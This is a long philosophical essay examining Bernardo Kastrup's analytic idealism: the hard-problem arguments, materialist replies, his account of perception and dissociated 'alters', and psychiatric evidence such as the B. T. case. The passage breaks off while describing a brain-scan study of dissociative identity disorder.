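Rosenberg first makes the point with the Game of Life, a grid of squares that switch on and off according to fixed rules. In a world made only of this grid, "on" would mean nothing except "not off". *Chapter 2*, a summary on the website Physics Forums, gives the argument in three steps. The facts about such a world do not imply that anyone in it has experiences. If they don't, neither do the facts about a purely physical world, which are also bare differences. So no set of purely physical facts implies that there is experience.

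Experiences also differ from one another. Yellow looks more like orange than like red, and you could give each of these differences a number. But you would get the numbers by comparing the colours, and you couldn't work out what the colours look like from the numbers alone. In the same way, if you know only that Anna is three years older than Ben and five years older than Carl, you can't tell how old any of them is.

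Kastrup concludes that a pattern of differences does not determine the experience, drawing on Rosenberg's best-known illustration. In Kastrup's retelling, a field of tightly packed red and yellow dots looks orange from a distance. The pattern consists of the size and arrangement of the dots and the gap in wavelength between red and yellow light. If the red dots are replaced with green ones chosen to keep that gap the same, the pattern doesn't change, but the field no longer looks orange.

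The example of the dots is weaker than the argument it illustrates. Suppose that the yellow light has a wavelength of 580 nanometres, the red 650 and the green 510. Red and green each differ from yellow by 70 nanometres, but their wavelengths are different, and so are the responses of the light-sensitive cells in the eye. No materialist thinks that the gap alone determines what we see. Rosenberg could answer that wavelengths and cell responses are only further differences, which is true on his account of physics. But that answer relies on the general argument, and the example adds no support for it.

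### How materialists reply

Illusionists agree that nobody will deduce felt qualities from physics, but say this is because felt qualities don't exist. According to the philosopher Keith Frankish, our brains represent their own states as having a private, felt character that those states don't have. Scientists then need to explain why we are so convinced that we have such experiences. This is a question about how the brain produces judgements, so it belongs with what Chalmers calls the easy problems.

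If illusionism is true, Kastrup's first premise is false. Kastrup responds by quoting Galen Strawson, who called the denial of consciousness "the silliest claim ever made". Tartaglia gives more of an argument in *What Is at Stake in Illusionism?* He agrees with Frankish that materialists have to regard experience as an illusion, but thinks this undermines their position, because we formed our picture of the physical world from experience. Illusionists might answer that a camera gathers information about its surroundings without feeling anything, and that brains could do the same. That would explain how we came to know about the world, but many people will still find it easier to doubt materialism than to doubt that they feel pain.

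Other materialists accept that experience is real and say that the gap is in our concepts, not in the world. A man with amnesia could read a detailed biography of himself without realising who it was about. However carefully he studied it, he couldn't deduce "that's me" from what it said about its subject. If he later made the connection, he would learn that he and the subject were the same person. On this view, pain is a brain process that we can think about in two ways, one we get from being in pain and the other from neuroscience. We can't deduce one description from the other, but both describe the same event.

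The philosopher Philip Goff, who criticizes both materialism and Kastrup, thinks feeling pain tells us what pain is. If pain were the firing of certain nerve fibres, we would know this just from being in pain, and we don't. One reply is that two independent concepts could each reveal the nature of the same thing. Goff tries to rule this out with a principle he calls Minimal Rationalism, but according to *Dual carving and minimal rationalism* (2021), his argument needs a stronger version of the principle than he has justified.

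*Consciousness and Fundamental Reality*, a review of Goff's book of the same name, offers another reply. Goff's argument is aimed at people who say that pain and the brain process are identical, but some materialists say only that pain depends wholly on the brain process, as a statue depends on its clay. The Blog of the APA's *Comment on Grounding Physicalism and the Explanatory Gap* (2018) describes an objection to this view, which it attributes to a critic called Blaesi. If these materialists leave the dependence unexplained, the explanatory gap remains, and if they try to close it, they have to give up their reasons for adopting this kind of materialism.

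Many scientists are untroubled by this. In an exchange with Goff, the neuroscientists Anil Seth and Kevin Mitchell replied that a science of consciousness is doing well if it links brain mechanisms to kinds of experience and its predictions hold up in the laboratory, and that we don't ask for more in other areas of science. In *The Problem with Materialism and the Explanatory Power of Panpsychism*, Goff (2018) says he doesn't ask neuroscientists for more either. He does ask materialists for more, because they claim that everything is ultimately physical, and with water or heat we can see how the physical facts produce the thing we wanted to explain. Murphy (2022), in *Philip Goff on Brute Identity Theory*, questions whether explaining our inner world is science's job at all.

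The reply about concepts shows that materialism could be true even if we can never deduce experience from physics, so Kastrup can't conclude that experience isn't physical just because nobody could deduce it. But the reply doesn't explain why a given brain process should be pain rather than an itch or no experience at all, and materialists have no agreed explanation.

### Does materialism leave experience without effects?

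In an essay for the Institute of Art and Ideas, *Consciousness Cannot Have Evolved*, Kastrup argues that materialists can't use evolution to explain why we are conscious. Natural selection preserves traits that help us survive, such as a pancreas that makes insulin. For a materialist, he says, everything that happens is the result of quantities such as charge and mass. The look of red is not a quantity. Telling Helen Keller, who was blind, that red light oscillates about 430 trillion times a second would not have taught her what red looks like. So if materialism is true, felt qualities do nothing, and natural selection cannot have favoured them.

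The biologist Jerry Coyne answered that consciousness might be a by-product of some useful trait, according to Mind Matters News' *Kastrup* (2020). The heart's thumping, for example, comes with pumping blood but has no use of its own. Coyne's reply shows that a useless feature can evolve. But it would be strange if the unpleasantness of a burn had nothing to do with why we pull our hand away, and most materialists don't want to claim that.

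Goff argues that they don't have to. He is a panpsychist, and in *A conscious universe* he explains that he takes physical properties such as mass and charge to be forms of consciousness, so he has no stake in defending materialism. He debated Kastrup at an online philosophy festival in 2020, and they then continued the argument in print.

Goff (2020), in *Response to Bernardo Kastrup*, relies on Leibniz's law, the rule that if A and B are the same thing, whatever is true of A is true of B. Most materialists say that a pain is a brain state or consists entirely of brain states. If the pain *is* a brain state, and that brain state makes you pull your hand away, then the pain makes you pull your hand away. Goff suspects that Kastrup has confused the claim that experience is physical with the claim that it doesn't exist.

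Kastrup (2020), in *Further reply to Philip Goff*, had cited a passage by Chalmers in his support. In it, Chalmers sets out an argument that materialists use against dualists:

1. Experience affects physical events, as when pain makes your arm move.
2. Every physical event that has a cause has a complete physical explanation.
3. If so, then anything that affects physical events must itself have a physical basis, since otherwise such events would regularly have two independent causes.
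4. If experience has a physical basis, materialism is true.
5. So materialism is true.

Kastrup takes this to mean that, for a materialist, experience has no power of its own. Goff is right that Kastrup has misread the argument, which depends on the premise that experience *does* have effects.

Kastrup's other answer is that identifying qualities with quantities is a "silly word-game". He says we know what felt qualities are and define matter entirely in terms of quantities, so anyone who equates the two is ignoring the qualities. A materialist can reply that physicists use quantities to describe matter, which doesn't mean that matter consists of quantities. Similarly, a doctor describes a fever as 39.5 degrees, but the fever isn't a number, and the patient knows it by feeling it.

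A reader of Goff's website defended Kastrup by comparing materialists to philosophers who save free will by redefining it. Goff answered that this was a reason to reject materialism, not to think that materialists must deny that experience has effects. Whether they must deny it therefore depends on whether an experience could be a brain state. Readers whom the hard problem has already convinced that it couldn't be will find Kastrup's evolutionary argument persuasive, but they won't need it to reject materialism. Kastrup has not changed his mind. He told Mind Matters News, in *The Evolution (or Not) or Consciousness* (2020), that consciousness cannot have evolved because it performs no function in a materialist's world.

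In the debate, Goff also tried to use the hard problem against idealism. Kastrup believes that the world outside us is more like thoughts and feelings than colours, and that we evolved to perceive it as coloured because colour lets us take in our surroundings at a glance. Goff objected that this explains why perception is useful but not how a feeling in the world becomes a colour in us. Kastrup replied that one quality often gives rise to another, as when fear leads to pessimistic thoughts, and that this is nothing like getting qualities from numbers. He suggested one might, in principle, deduce the perception of pleasant warmth and white hues from peaceful feelings of kindness in the world outside.

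Kastrup is right that he doesn't have to derive experience from something that has none, but his example is unconvincing. We can see why someone who is afraid expects the worst, but nothing about kindness suggests that it should look white rather than green. He complained that materialists could just as easily pair spin with warmth as with coldness, and his own pairing of kindness with white seems no less arbitrary.

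### Which theory is simpler, and which predicts more?

Kastrup calls materialism "inflationary". He argues that everyone has to accept that experience exists, and that materialists then add a second kind of thing, matter outside experience, while idealists add nothing to experience.

Materialists, like idealists, believe in only one basic kind of thing. Richard Carrier, an American historian who also writes on philosophy, points out in a long and abusive critique of Kastrup that for a materialist, experience is a physical process and not an extra kind of thing. The philosopher Adam Pautz thinks there are strong arguments against identifying experiences with physical states, but grants that doing so would give us a maximally simple and uniform view of reality. Kastrup can count two basic kinds of thing in materialism only by assuming that materialists will fail to explain experience physically.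 His claim about simplicity therefore depends on the hard problem and gives idealism no independent support.

A theory's simplicity also depends on how complicated its explanations are, not just on how many kinds of thing it includes. Shani compares theories to systems of logic, where starting with fewer rules makes proofs longer. Similarly, rejecting matter might require such a convoluted account of ordinary life that believing in matter would be simpler. Kastrup says he agrees "unreservedly". He now accepts that his rule against unnecessary inferences holds only if avoiding them doesn't make a theory disproportionately complicated.

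Kastrup asks how brain activity could match experience so closely if materialism were false, and then offers an idealist explanation. Carrier says he should be asking "Why is there even a brain?" If minds arise from matter, we should expect them to need a complicated physical organ, whereas if reality is a mind, there might have been no brains or quarks, and the world might have behaved like a cartoon or a dream. Carrier argues that idealists can add assumptions until their theory fits the world we see, as Ptolemy added circles to the orbits of the planets, but each added assumption makes the theory less probable.

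Invented numbers can illustrate the objection. Suppose you start by giving idealism and materialism equal chances, then judge that the dependence of minds on brains is ten times as likely under materialism as under idealism. That evidence should raise your confidence in materialism from 50% to 10/11, or about 91%. But Kastrup would ask you to consider also that experience exists at all. If you think this is ten times as likely under idealism, your confidence in materialism returns to 50%. Carrier would reject that second estimate, because he thinks materialists already have plausible explanations of experience.

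Some of Carrier's other points apply to Berkeley's idealism but not to Kastrup's. He imagines a brain scanner that sets off a bomb and burns down a forest with nobody watching, and he says we can't change the world just by thinking about it. Kastrup can agree with both, because he thinks the world is in a universal mind, not in ours. Carrier also exaggerates what materialism predicts. A universe of thin gas with no brains in it would be just as physical as ours, and materialists learned about quarks from experiments, like everyone else.

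The question about brains is harder for Kastrup to answer. He holds that a brain is what experience looks like from outside. If he is right, brain activity and experience must match, but it doesn't follow that experience should look like billions of connected cells, or that damage to one small area should take away a person's ability to recognise faces. A materialist expects something of this kind, because on that view the cells produce experience.

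## How does a world made of mind work, according to Kastrup?

If the world consists of experience, Kastrup has to explain why it looks and behaves as though it consisted of matter. In "The Universe in Consciousness", Kastrup sets himself five questions:

- How do many short-lived experiences arise in one enduring consciousness?
- How do private minds form within it, so that you can't read my thoughts?
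- Why do we perceive solid, coloured objects if what surrounds us is more like thought?
- Why does brain activity match experience so closely if brains don't produce it?
- Why do we all seem to live in the same world, and why does it ignore our wishes?

Kastrup explains private minds by dissociation, a break in the links between mental contents that leaves some unable to evoke others. He takes every living being to be an "alter", a dissociated centre of experience within the universal consciousness. His answers about perception, brains and the shared world all assume that one mind can divide like this, though whether it can is a separate problem.

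### Experiences as excitations

Kastrup answers the first question by comparing consciousness to a dancer. In his view, the smell of coffee and a pang of regret are different patterns of activity in one consciousness, just as a waltz and a tango are different movements of one dancer. He calls these patterns "excitations" and holds that consciousness produces them by its own nature, without an outside cause.

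The term "excitation" comes from physics. In quantum field theory, an electron is a particular excitation of a field that extends through all of space, rather than a tiny ball. The field remains as electrons appear and disappear. Kastrup proposes to keep the equations and change only what we take them to describe, replacing the field with universal consciousness. He expects physics to keep all its predictive power.

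He is probably right about that, because the equations don't specify what a field ultimately is. That also means they don't support idealism, since they would work equally well if the field were not mental. Kastrup also doesn't say which excitations correspond to which experiences.

In his doctoral dissertation in philosophy, *Analytic Idealism*, Kastrup (2019) adds that nobody could experience universal consciousness in an unexcited state, and likens that state to empty space. This is puzzling, because if consciousness is felt experience, a consciousness without experiences doesn't seem to be conscious. Kastrup could reply that it has the capacity for experience, but we aren't directly aware of a bare capacity, so this reply would weaken his claim to explain the world using only the kind of thing we know best.

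### From mental activity to perception

Kastrup believes that universal consciousness had no perceptions before life began. It had only "thoughts", his term for every experience that isn't a perception, including feelings. When the first alter formed, the mental activity outside its boundary began to affect it. The alter could not share that activity, but it could experience the effect, which Kastrup identifies with perception. He compares the effect to an interference pattern, like the one that forms where two sets of ripples meet.

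In Kastrup's view, matter is the *extrinsic appearance* of mental activity, meaning how that activity looks from across a boundary. Our sense organs are what the boundary itself looks like. Your mental activity also affects the mental activity around you, for example when you push a door open.

Kastrup finds a precedent in psychology for influence across a boundary. A feeling that someone can't bring to mind may still change how that person thinks and behaves, so mental contents can affect each other even when neither can evoke the other. This makes the idea reasonable, but Kastrup still has to explain why the thoughts around us look like trees and tables, since a buried grief might make someone short-tempered without ever looking like an object with shape and colour.

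One of his explanations is that evolution favoured perceptions that are useful, like the icons in Hoffman's computer desktop analogy, over accurate ones. He also used this argument against Goff. Kastrup draws as well on a mathematical argument by the neuroscientist Karl Friston and two colleagues. As Kastrup summarises it, an organism whose internal states mirrored its surroundings perfectly would have no limit on its internal disorder and would eventually fall apart. To survive, it has to represent its surroundings in a compressed code. Kastrup suggests that colours, sounds and textures are our code for the thoughts outside us.

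Both explanations give a reason why perception would leave things out. They do less to explain why perceptions differ in kind from thoughts, because a compressed recording of a song is still sound, and a summary of an argument is still made of thoughts. As Kastrup acknowledges, Friston's mathematics applies whatever the world ultimately is, so materialists can use it too.

### A person, a tree and a surgeon

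Suppose Ruth is awake during brain surgery and looking at an oak tree through the window while a surgeon looks at her exposed brain.

A materialist would say that Ruth sees the oak because it reflects light into her eyes and cells in her visual cortex respond. Kastrup accepts this as a description of how things appear. He thinks that plants are alters, so for him the oak is what another living being's experience looks like from outside. That experience affects the mental activity around it, which then affects Ruth, and we would describe these events as light bouncing off the leaves and reaching her retina. Her resulting perception of green and brown shapes exists in her mind and need not resemble anything the oak experiences. If she looked at a boulder instead, she would be seeing the appearance of universal consciousness outside all the alters, because a boulder has no experience of its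 own.

Ruth's experience of seeing the oak also affects the surroundings she shares with the surgeon, and through them the surgeon, who perceives a soft, pinkish organ. With the right instruments, the surgeon could also detect electrical activity in it. Kastrup thinks this activity is what Ruth's seeing looks like from outside, and that it doesn't produce her seeing. The surgeon is having an experience as well, so anyone who examined the surgeon's brain would find activity there.

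| | For a materialist | For Kastrup |
|---|---|---|
| **The oak** | A physical organism, which doesn't depend on any mind | The appearance of the oak's own experience, whatever that is like |
| **Ruth's perception of the oak** | A process in Ruth's brain, or something that such a process produces | A coded representation, in Ruth's mind, of mental activity outside it |
| **Ruth's brain** | The organ that produces her experience | The appearance of her experience to others |
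| **The surgeon's perception of Ruth's brain** | A process in the surgeon's brain, or something that such a process produces | A coded representation, in the surgeon's mind, of Ruth's experience |

Ruth might see a flash of light if the surgeon touched her visual cortex with an electrode, which seems to show that brains cause experience. Kastrup (2017) replies to cases like this in *On the Plausibility of Idealism*, a *Disputatio* paper that answers thirteen objections. He would say that the electrode is also the appearance of mental activity, and that this activity disrupts Ruth's experience from outside. Mental events often disrupt each other, as when a worrying thought spoils a good mood.

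The reply is consistent, but it doesn't explain why the effect depends on where the electrode touches. Localised brain damage already raised the same difficulty for Kastrup. He can trace the nerves from the eyes to the visual cortex, as a materialist would, but he regards them as only part of how Ruth's experience looks from the outside.

A further objection is that Ruth isn't aware of any experience corresponding to the workings of her liver. Kastrup says that a living body is nothing but the appearance of experience, so those workings must be the appearance of some experience too. In his dissertation he singles out this objection as posing "some legitimate difficulties".

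Kastrup's answer relies on metaconsciousness, the awareness of one's own experience. For example, a driver's foot may be halfway to the brake before the driver is aware of any danger. Kastrup suggests that the driver has already consciously seen the danger but isn't yet aware of having seen it. He cites neuroscientists who have found evidence that people experience more than they can report. But the claim that an experience accompanies the working of the liver goes much further than the claim that people see things they can't report, and Kastrup accepts it mainly because his theory requires it.

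### The dashboard comparison

In Essentia Foundation's *The fantasy behind Sabine Hossenfelder’s superdeterminism*, an essay on quantum physics, Kastrup compares perception to the dashboard of an aeroplane. Our sense organs are the plane's sensors, and our perceptions are the dials. The dials display something only when the sensors measure the world outside. That world is still there when the sensors measure nothing, but it is different from what the dials display. Kastrup uses the word "physical" for what appears on the dials, so he calls physics "a science of the dials".

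Essentia Foundation's *Analytic Idealism and the possibility of a meta-conscious cosmic mind*, published in July 2025, restates the comparison with a pilot who can't see out at all. The instrument readings are useful symbols of the surroundings but not a mirror image of them. We could extend this to Ruth and the surgeon by imagining a second aeroplane that appears as a blip on the first one's radar. The blip carries information about the other aeroplane, but it looks nothing like the view from that aeroplane's cockpit.

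The dashboard comparison shows how perceptions could be reliable without resembling what they represent, but it doesn't show what the world outside is made of. An altimeter usually measures air pressure, and air is as physical as the altimeter. A materialist can therefore accept that perception is like a dashboard and still believe that the world outside consists of matter. Kastrup's claim that the world in itself isn't physical follows partly from his definition of "physical", which covers only the readings. Materialists also use the word for whatever causes the readings.

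He also argues from experiments on entangled particles, in which the result of measuring one particle is linked to what physicists choose to measure on the other. He takes these experiments to show that physical properties don't exist until someone measures them. Physicists disagree about how to interpret the results. Even if he is right, the experiments would show only that something without those properties lies behind our measurements, and he would need a further argument to show that it is mental.

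### Solipsism

Solipsists believe that only their own mind exists and that other people are figments of it. Kastrup says in his *Disputatio* paper that idealists, by contrast, believe other people have inner lives and that the world carries on outside any one person's mind. He adds that idealists have to explain why brain activity matches what people report, whereas a solipsist can say "I dreamt it that way".

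This answers the charge, because nothing in Kastrup's theory implies that other people are figments. He also argues that idealism, unlike solipsism, is falsifiable because we should discard it if it can't explain such facts. This is less convincing. Everyone knew these facts before he proposed his theory, so explaining them, though worthwhile, isn't the same as making a prediction that could turn out to be wrong.

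In his dissertation, Kastrup argues that one kind of idealism, unlike his own, would collapse into solipsism. In that theory, the universal mind dreams up the images we perceive and broadcasts them to each of us, with nothing behind the images. Kastrup objects that we would then be like two televisions tuned to the same channel, which can show the same film but can't show each other in it. He concludes that the theory cannot explain why we meet other conscious beings in the dream.

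The objection assumes that the broadcast goes only one way. In an online game, a server receives each player's moves and sends pictures of them to the other players, and a dreaming mind might do something similar. Kastrup could fairly say that a picture of another player then represents something beyond itself, as he thinks perceptions do. But the trees and tables in the dream could still be only pictures, so he hasn't ruled out this version.

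### Why can't we change the world by wishing?

Samuel Johnson claimed to refute Berkeley by kicking a large stone. Kastrup replies that the stone's hardness is something Johnson felt, so it can't show that the stone exists outside experience. A better objection is that if the world is mental, we ought to be able to change it by imagining it differently. Kastrup answers that much of what happens even in our own minds is outside our control. We don't choose our nightmares, and people with obsessive-compulsive disorder can't simply dismiss the thoughts that trouble them. In his view, the activity we perceive as the outside world belongs to a part of universal consciousness we are dissociated from, so we should expect to have even less control over it.

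This reply succeeds, but it leaves the harder question of why the world is so orderly. Nightmares are chaotic as well as beyond our control, whereas planets follow their orbits with great precision. Kastrup says it would be a mistake to attribute human traits to universal consciousness. Our thoughts are changeable because our ancestors had to react quickly to survive, and universal consciousness never faced that pressure. It might simply be its nature to behave regularly. Materialists likewise hold that it is simply the nature of matter to obey certain laws, and neither side explains why there are laws at all.

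Kastrup is entitled to treat the laws of nature as basic, but he is inconsistent about how far we can generalize from the human mind. In the 2018 paper, he calls it our best sample of how universal consciousness works, and he uses it to argue that thoughts in universal consciousness evoke one another and can become dissociated. Those features might also be products of our evolution. If we can't infer anything about the universal mind from human disorderliness, he needs to explain why we can draw inferences from human dissociation.

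### How can we all share one world?

Kastrup compares individual minds, which he calls alters, to whirlpools in a single stream. In his view, two people at a table see the same table because the same mental activity surrounds and affects them both. One objection is that a world like a dream would have to be private, since people don't normally share dreams. Kastrup thinks this assumes that each mind is inside a body, whereas idealists hold that bodies are inside a mind.

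Like the materialist's explanation, this one traces the two people's perceptions to a common cause, and it works equally well. It also means Kastrup doesn't need Berkeley's God to keep a tree in existence when no one is looking at it.

Critics may ask whether Kastrup has merely renamed matter. He replies that he only extends mind, a kind of thing we already know, which is like inferring that the Earth continues past the horizon. Materialism, he says, is like inferring a second, "shadow" Earth. He adds that the two theories have different consequences, and that difference is enough to answer the charge. If he is right, death ends a dissociation but not consciousness itself.

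Two people at a table also see it from different sides. We ordinarily explain this by their different locations, but Kastrup believes space is only a quality of experience. In his dissertation, he suggests different regions of space correspond to different segments of universal consciousness, which would give him a substitute for location. He doesn't explain what makes one segment nearer to the table than another.

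### What existed before life?

In *A new proof of God*, a blog post about Kastrup's article defending theology, Coyne (2014) objects that we have plenty of evidence about the universe before consciousness evolved. Scientists have tested hypotheses about that period and confirmed some. Coyne concludes that the universe existed, with properties of its own, before anyone was conscious of it.

In the 2017 paper, Kastrup replies that this begs the question because it assumes that consciousness began with living things, which idealists deny. He believes that universal consciousness existed first and that its experiences were what we now describe as the early universe. In *Bernardo Kastrup, Richard Watson, and Mike Levin*, a podcast conversation with Watson, who studies evolution, and the biologist Michael Levin, he adds that natural selection explains how abilities such as self-reflection arose,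 but not how experience came to exist at all.

Coyne's evidence shows that the universe is older than any animal's mind. Kastrup agrees, so the objection fails against him, though it would succeed against someone who thought that the world depends on animals like us perceiving it.

A strange consequence of his position is that, strictly speaking, there was no matter before the first alter, because he holds that matter is how mental activity looks to an alter. When astronomers say that a star formed thirteen billion years ago, Kastrup has to take them to mean that there was mental activity that would have looked like a star to an observer. Their calculations can stay the same as long as that activity had the structure they describe.

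Time is a more serious difficulty. In the podcast, Kastrup says of the beginning of life that "given enough time, it was bound to happen". Yet he holds that time exists only as a quality of experience. The philosopher Susan Schneider has objected that experience can't be fundamental if time isn't, because experience flows from moment to moment and a timeless experience is a contradiction.

Kastrup answers that you always remember the past and expect the future in the present, so careful introspection never finds anything else. He concludes that the flow of time is a story we tell ourselves. But even if you can only remember yesterday now, it doesn't follow that yesterday never happened. Hearing a melody also seems to involve change, and telling a story normally takes time. Kastrup says our language forces us to talk as if time were basic, and that such talk can be indirectly true of a timeless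 reality. Physicists who think time emerges from something more fundamental face a similar problem, but they don't also have to explain how there could be experience without time.

Coyne also objects to the step from brains to the universe. Kastrup argues that matter in a living brain is the appearance of experience, and that we have no reason to think matter elsewhere is different. Coyne calls this a false analogy because the universe, unlike a person, can't tell us that it is conscious.

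In his 2017 paper, Kastrup answers a similar doubt with the example of a brain exposed during surgery. Nothing about how it looks or feels to the touch suggests a lifetime of love affairs and disappointments, and it is made of the same kinds of atoms as everything else. This is a good reason not to dismiss the idea that stars and clouds are the appearance of experience just because they don't look conscious. It doesn't show that the idea is true, though, and Coyne is right that for brains we have people's reports. Kastrup's case for the wider claim has to rest on its simplicity and on the failures he sees in materialism.

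### Why rocks and chairs have no experience of their own

Although Kastrup holds that everything is mental, he denies that everything has a mind. He thinks a rock is an appearance within consciousness but is not itself conscious, much as a ripple is part of a pond without being a pond.

His main argument is about the boundaries between minds. Following the philosopher Freya Mathews, Kastrup argues that these can't be a matter of convenience, as the boundaries of a car are. If spark plugs are part of a car because it can't run without them, then so are fuel, air to burn it in and a road to grip, and we stop the list wherever it suits us. He thinks living bodies have boundaries that don't depend on our choice. You feel what touches your skin but not what touches the wall, and you can lift your arm just by intending to, but not your chair.

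Kastrup also draws on quantum physics. In the 1930s, the mathematician John von Neumann reasoned that when two inanimate systems interact, they become entangled and form an indivisible whole, which grows with each further interaction. Kastrup infers that the entire inanimate universe is one such whole, so it would be arbitrary to pick out a rock as a separate subject. He exempts living observers because they can perform measurements, but most physicists don't think a measurement requires a living observer. If living bodies become entangled with their surroundings like everything else, the argument also counts against separate human subjects.

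Panpsychists start instead with the experiences of particles, which most of them think combine to form minds like ours. Many of them would agree with Kastrup that a rock has no experience of its own, because they think the particles in a rock don't combine in the right way. Unlike Kastrup, though, they think the particles themselves have experiences.

Kastrup thinks panpsychists confuse the structure of an image with the structure of what it shows. The picture of a newsreader on a television consists of pixels, but the newsreader doesn't. Similarly, physicists find particles when they examine bodies as we perceive them, but it doesn't follow that the mind behind a body consists of tiny minds. The argument is effective against anyone whose only reason for believing in tiny minds is that bodies divide into particles. By rejecting tiny minds, Kastrup avoids having to explain how many small subjects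 could merge into one, though he has to explain how one subject could become many.

Kastrup draws the line at metabolism, the chemical activity that keeps organisms alive. Every living thing has it, and he argues that even simple organisms behave a little as we do. Some amoebae, for example, collect grains of sand and build themselves symmetrical, vase-shaped shells. He doesn't count robots, because people design them to imitate living things.

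Metabolism doesn't always coincide with what a person can feel and control. Ruth can't feel her liver at work or move it at will, but it metabolises. In the rubber-hand illusion, people feel a brush on something that isn't part of their body. An amoeba is a single cell. If it is an alter, Kastrup needs to explain why each of Ruth's white blood cells, which metabolise and crawl in much the same way, is not an alter too.

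## How could one mind become many?

If Kastrup is right, Ruth, her surgeon and the oak outside the window all belong to one consciousness. Yet Ruth can't feel what the surgeon feels, and neither of them knows what the rest of the universe is experiencing. The decombination problem is the difficulty of explaining how one universal mind could contain many private minds. Chalmers called it the "decomposition problem" until the philosopher Miri Albahari objected that the name suggested the universe was decomposing.

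Materialists avoid this problem by saying that separate brains produce separate minds. Kastrup can't say this, because he thinks a brain is only how a mind looks from outside. He rejects panpsychism largely because he thinks small minds could never combine into a large one. If it is just as hard to see how a large mind could divide into small ones, he loses that reason for preferring idealism to panpsychism.

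### Points of view

Kastrup borrows his account of what needs explaining from the philosopher Sam Coleman, who defines a subject as a point of view attached to a private field of experience. Coleman argues that points of view can't combine. Suppose one subject sees only blue, another sees only red, and they merge into a larger subject that sees purple. The blue and the red may survive in some form, but no subject now sees only blue or only red. The two original points of view have disappeared, so they can't be parts of the new one.

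Shani, who also believes in a conscious cosmos, compares individual minds to vortices in an ocean. In his theory, the smallest vortices are the minds of elementary particles. Experience is more intense and more focused inside them, which separates them from the ocean, and they combine to form minds like ours. Kastrup objects that Shani has to explain both how the universal mind breaks up into tiny minds and how the tiny minds join up again. He also denies that focus could make an experience private, because when you concentrate on a word, you are still aware of what is at the edge of your vision. He thinks something must cut you off from other experiences altogether, and he proposes dissociation.

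### A mind as a network

In an ordinary mind, a feeling brings up an idea, the idea brings back a memory, and so on. Kastrup represents this as a graph in which each point is a mental content and each arrow is an association through which one content evokes another. In a normally integrated mind, you can get from any content to any other by following the arrows. Dissociation removes arrows until one part of the graph is disconnected from the rest, and that part is an alter.

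A simple example is a mind with only six contents. A tune evokes the memory of a summer by the sea, the summer evokes calm, and the calm evokes the tune. The thought of an old friend evokes the memory of a quarrel, the quarrel evokes guilt, and the guilt evokes the friend. The friend was there that summer, so the summer and the friend also evoke each other.

At first, every content can lead to the other five. The guilt, for example, leads to the friend, then to the summer, the calm and the tune. If we remove the arrow from the summer to the friend, the tune can no longer lead to the guilt, but the guilt can still lead to the tune because the friend still evokes the summer. The mind splits into two parts only when we also remove the arrow from the friend to the summer.

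| Starting from | All links intact | Link from summer to friend cut | Links cut in both directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| **The tune, the summer or the calm** | Can lead to all five others | Can lead only to the other two in this row | Can lead only to the other two in this row |
| **The friend, the quarrel or the guilt** | Can lead to all five others | Can lead to all five others | Can lead only to the other two in this row |
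| **Pairs in which one content can lead to the other, counting each direction** | 30 | 21 | 12 |

All six contents still exist, but someone who started from the guilt would never reach the tune. Kastrup thinks the universal consciousness is divided this way, and that this is why you can't read another person's thoughts just by shifting your attention.

The model describes limited access well, but whether it explains separate subjects is less clear. You may have a memory that nothing will ever bring back, but we don't conclude that it belongs to someone else. Experiences can also belong to one subject without evoking each other. If you hear a tune while your shoe pinches, you experience both, even if neither reminds you of the other.

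Kastrup could answer that the tune and the pinch are linked after all. He says that associated contents can follow one another, like the notes of a melody, or occur together, like the notes of a chord. But if being experienced together counts as a link, then the claim that no links join Ruth's experiences to the surgeon's partly restates the fact we wanted to explain, which is that nobody experiences them together.

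Kastrup also needs a way to tell association within a mind from influence between minds without assuming in advance where one mind ends and another begins. If Ruth mentions the sea, the surgeon may remember a childhood holiday. Kastrup would call this influence across a boundary rather than association. But he says that associations follow an implicit logic that connects the two contents, and the sea and the holiday are connected in that way too.

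### A woman who was blind only some of the time

Kastrup looks to psychiatry for evidence that a divided mind contains several subjects. People diagnosed with dissociative identity disorder, formerly called multiple personality disorder, seem to have two or more identities, or alters, that take control at different times. Living beings are conscious simultaneously (Ruth doesn't lose consciousness when the surgeon wakes up), so Kastrup needs alters to be conscious simultaneously too.

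Kastrup cites Morton Prince's study of a patient known as Miss Beauchamp, one of whose identities reportedly stayed active when it was not dealing with the outside world. He also cites the philosopher Stephen Braude, who describes identities that struggle for control of the body and sabotage each other's plans. In the Scientific American article *Could Multiple Personality Disorder Explain Life, the Universe and Everything?*, Kastrup, Crabtree and Kelly call the clinical evidence for simultaneous consciousness compelling. Adam Crabtree is a psychotherapist who has treated many severe cases. But such evidence depends heavily on what patients say and do, and a single mind that switched quickly between states and then filled in the gaps might give the same impression.

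Brain recordings provide a more objective test. *Sight and blindness in the same person* (Strasburger and Waldvogel, 2015) describes B. T., a German woman who lost her sight after an accident at age 20. For 15 years, her doctors wrongly blamed brain damage. She later showed ten identities in psychotherapy, and in the fourth year some of them began to see while others remained blind. She could switch between sighted and blind states within seconds.

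The psychologists measured her visual evoked potentials, the electrical responses of the visual cortex to visual stimuli. They found a normal response, with a sharp peak after about a tenth of a second, when a sighted identity was in control, but none when a blind identity was.

She could have produced this result by looking away, but an experienced tester was watching her eyes. Doctors had also found no response in a test when she first went blind, and they had tracked her gaze with infrared light. In *Multiple Personalities, Blindness and the Brain*, Neuroskeptic is less sure that she kept her eyes in focus. The psychologists thought she probably had, because the test images were large and bright, but they couldn't be certain. They suggest that her brain was blocking visual signals at an early stage, possibly in the thalamus, which relays signals from the eyes to the cortex. Healthy brains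 do something similar when the two eyes receive conflicting images and one image disappears from view.

The case is unusual even among people whose blindness has a psychological cause. The NESS's *A Unique Case of Psychogenic Blindness and Multiple Personality* (2026) cites a 2001 study of 72 such people, all of whom had normal responses. The article also criticises those who present B. T. as evidence that the brain merely receives consciousness from outside, because a brain that inhibits its own visual pathway would explain the result.

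Kastrup doesn't claim that consciousness reaches the brain from outside, so this criticism mostly doesn't apply to him. But B. T. is a poor illustration of his model, in which the experiences an alter can't reach still exist elsewhere in the larger mind. The missing brain response suggests that there was no visual experience at all while a blind identity was in control. Kastrup's view of what brain activity is gives him a particular reason to draw this conclusion. A blindfold also stops someone from seeing, without creating a second subject. The 72 other patients come closer to illustrating his model, because their brains responded to things they said they couldn't see. However, a response in the cortex doesn't prove that anyone experienced those things.

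### Patients and actors in a scanner

Kastrup also relies on a study designed to test whether patients might be playing a role. *Dissociative Part-Dependent Resting-State Activity in Dissociative Identity Disorder* (Schlumpf, Reinders and colleagues, 2014) compared 15 women with the disorder to 15 female actors. Each woman lay in a scanner with her eyes closed for two sessions of about five minutes, one as a detached identity that copes with daily life and the other as a fearful identity preoccupied with past trauma. The actors had read about such identities, watched a video of a patient switching between them, and practised at least three times.

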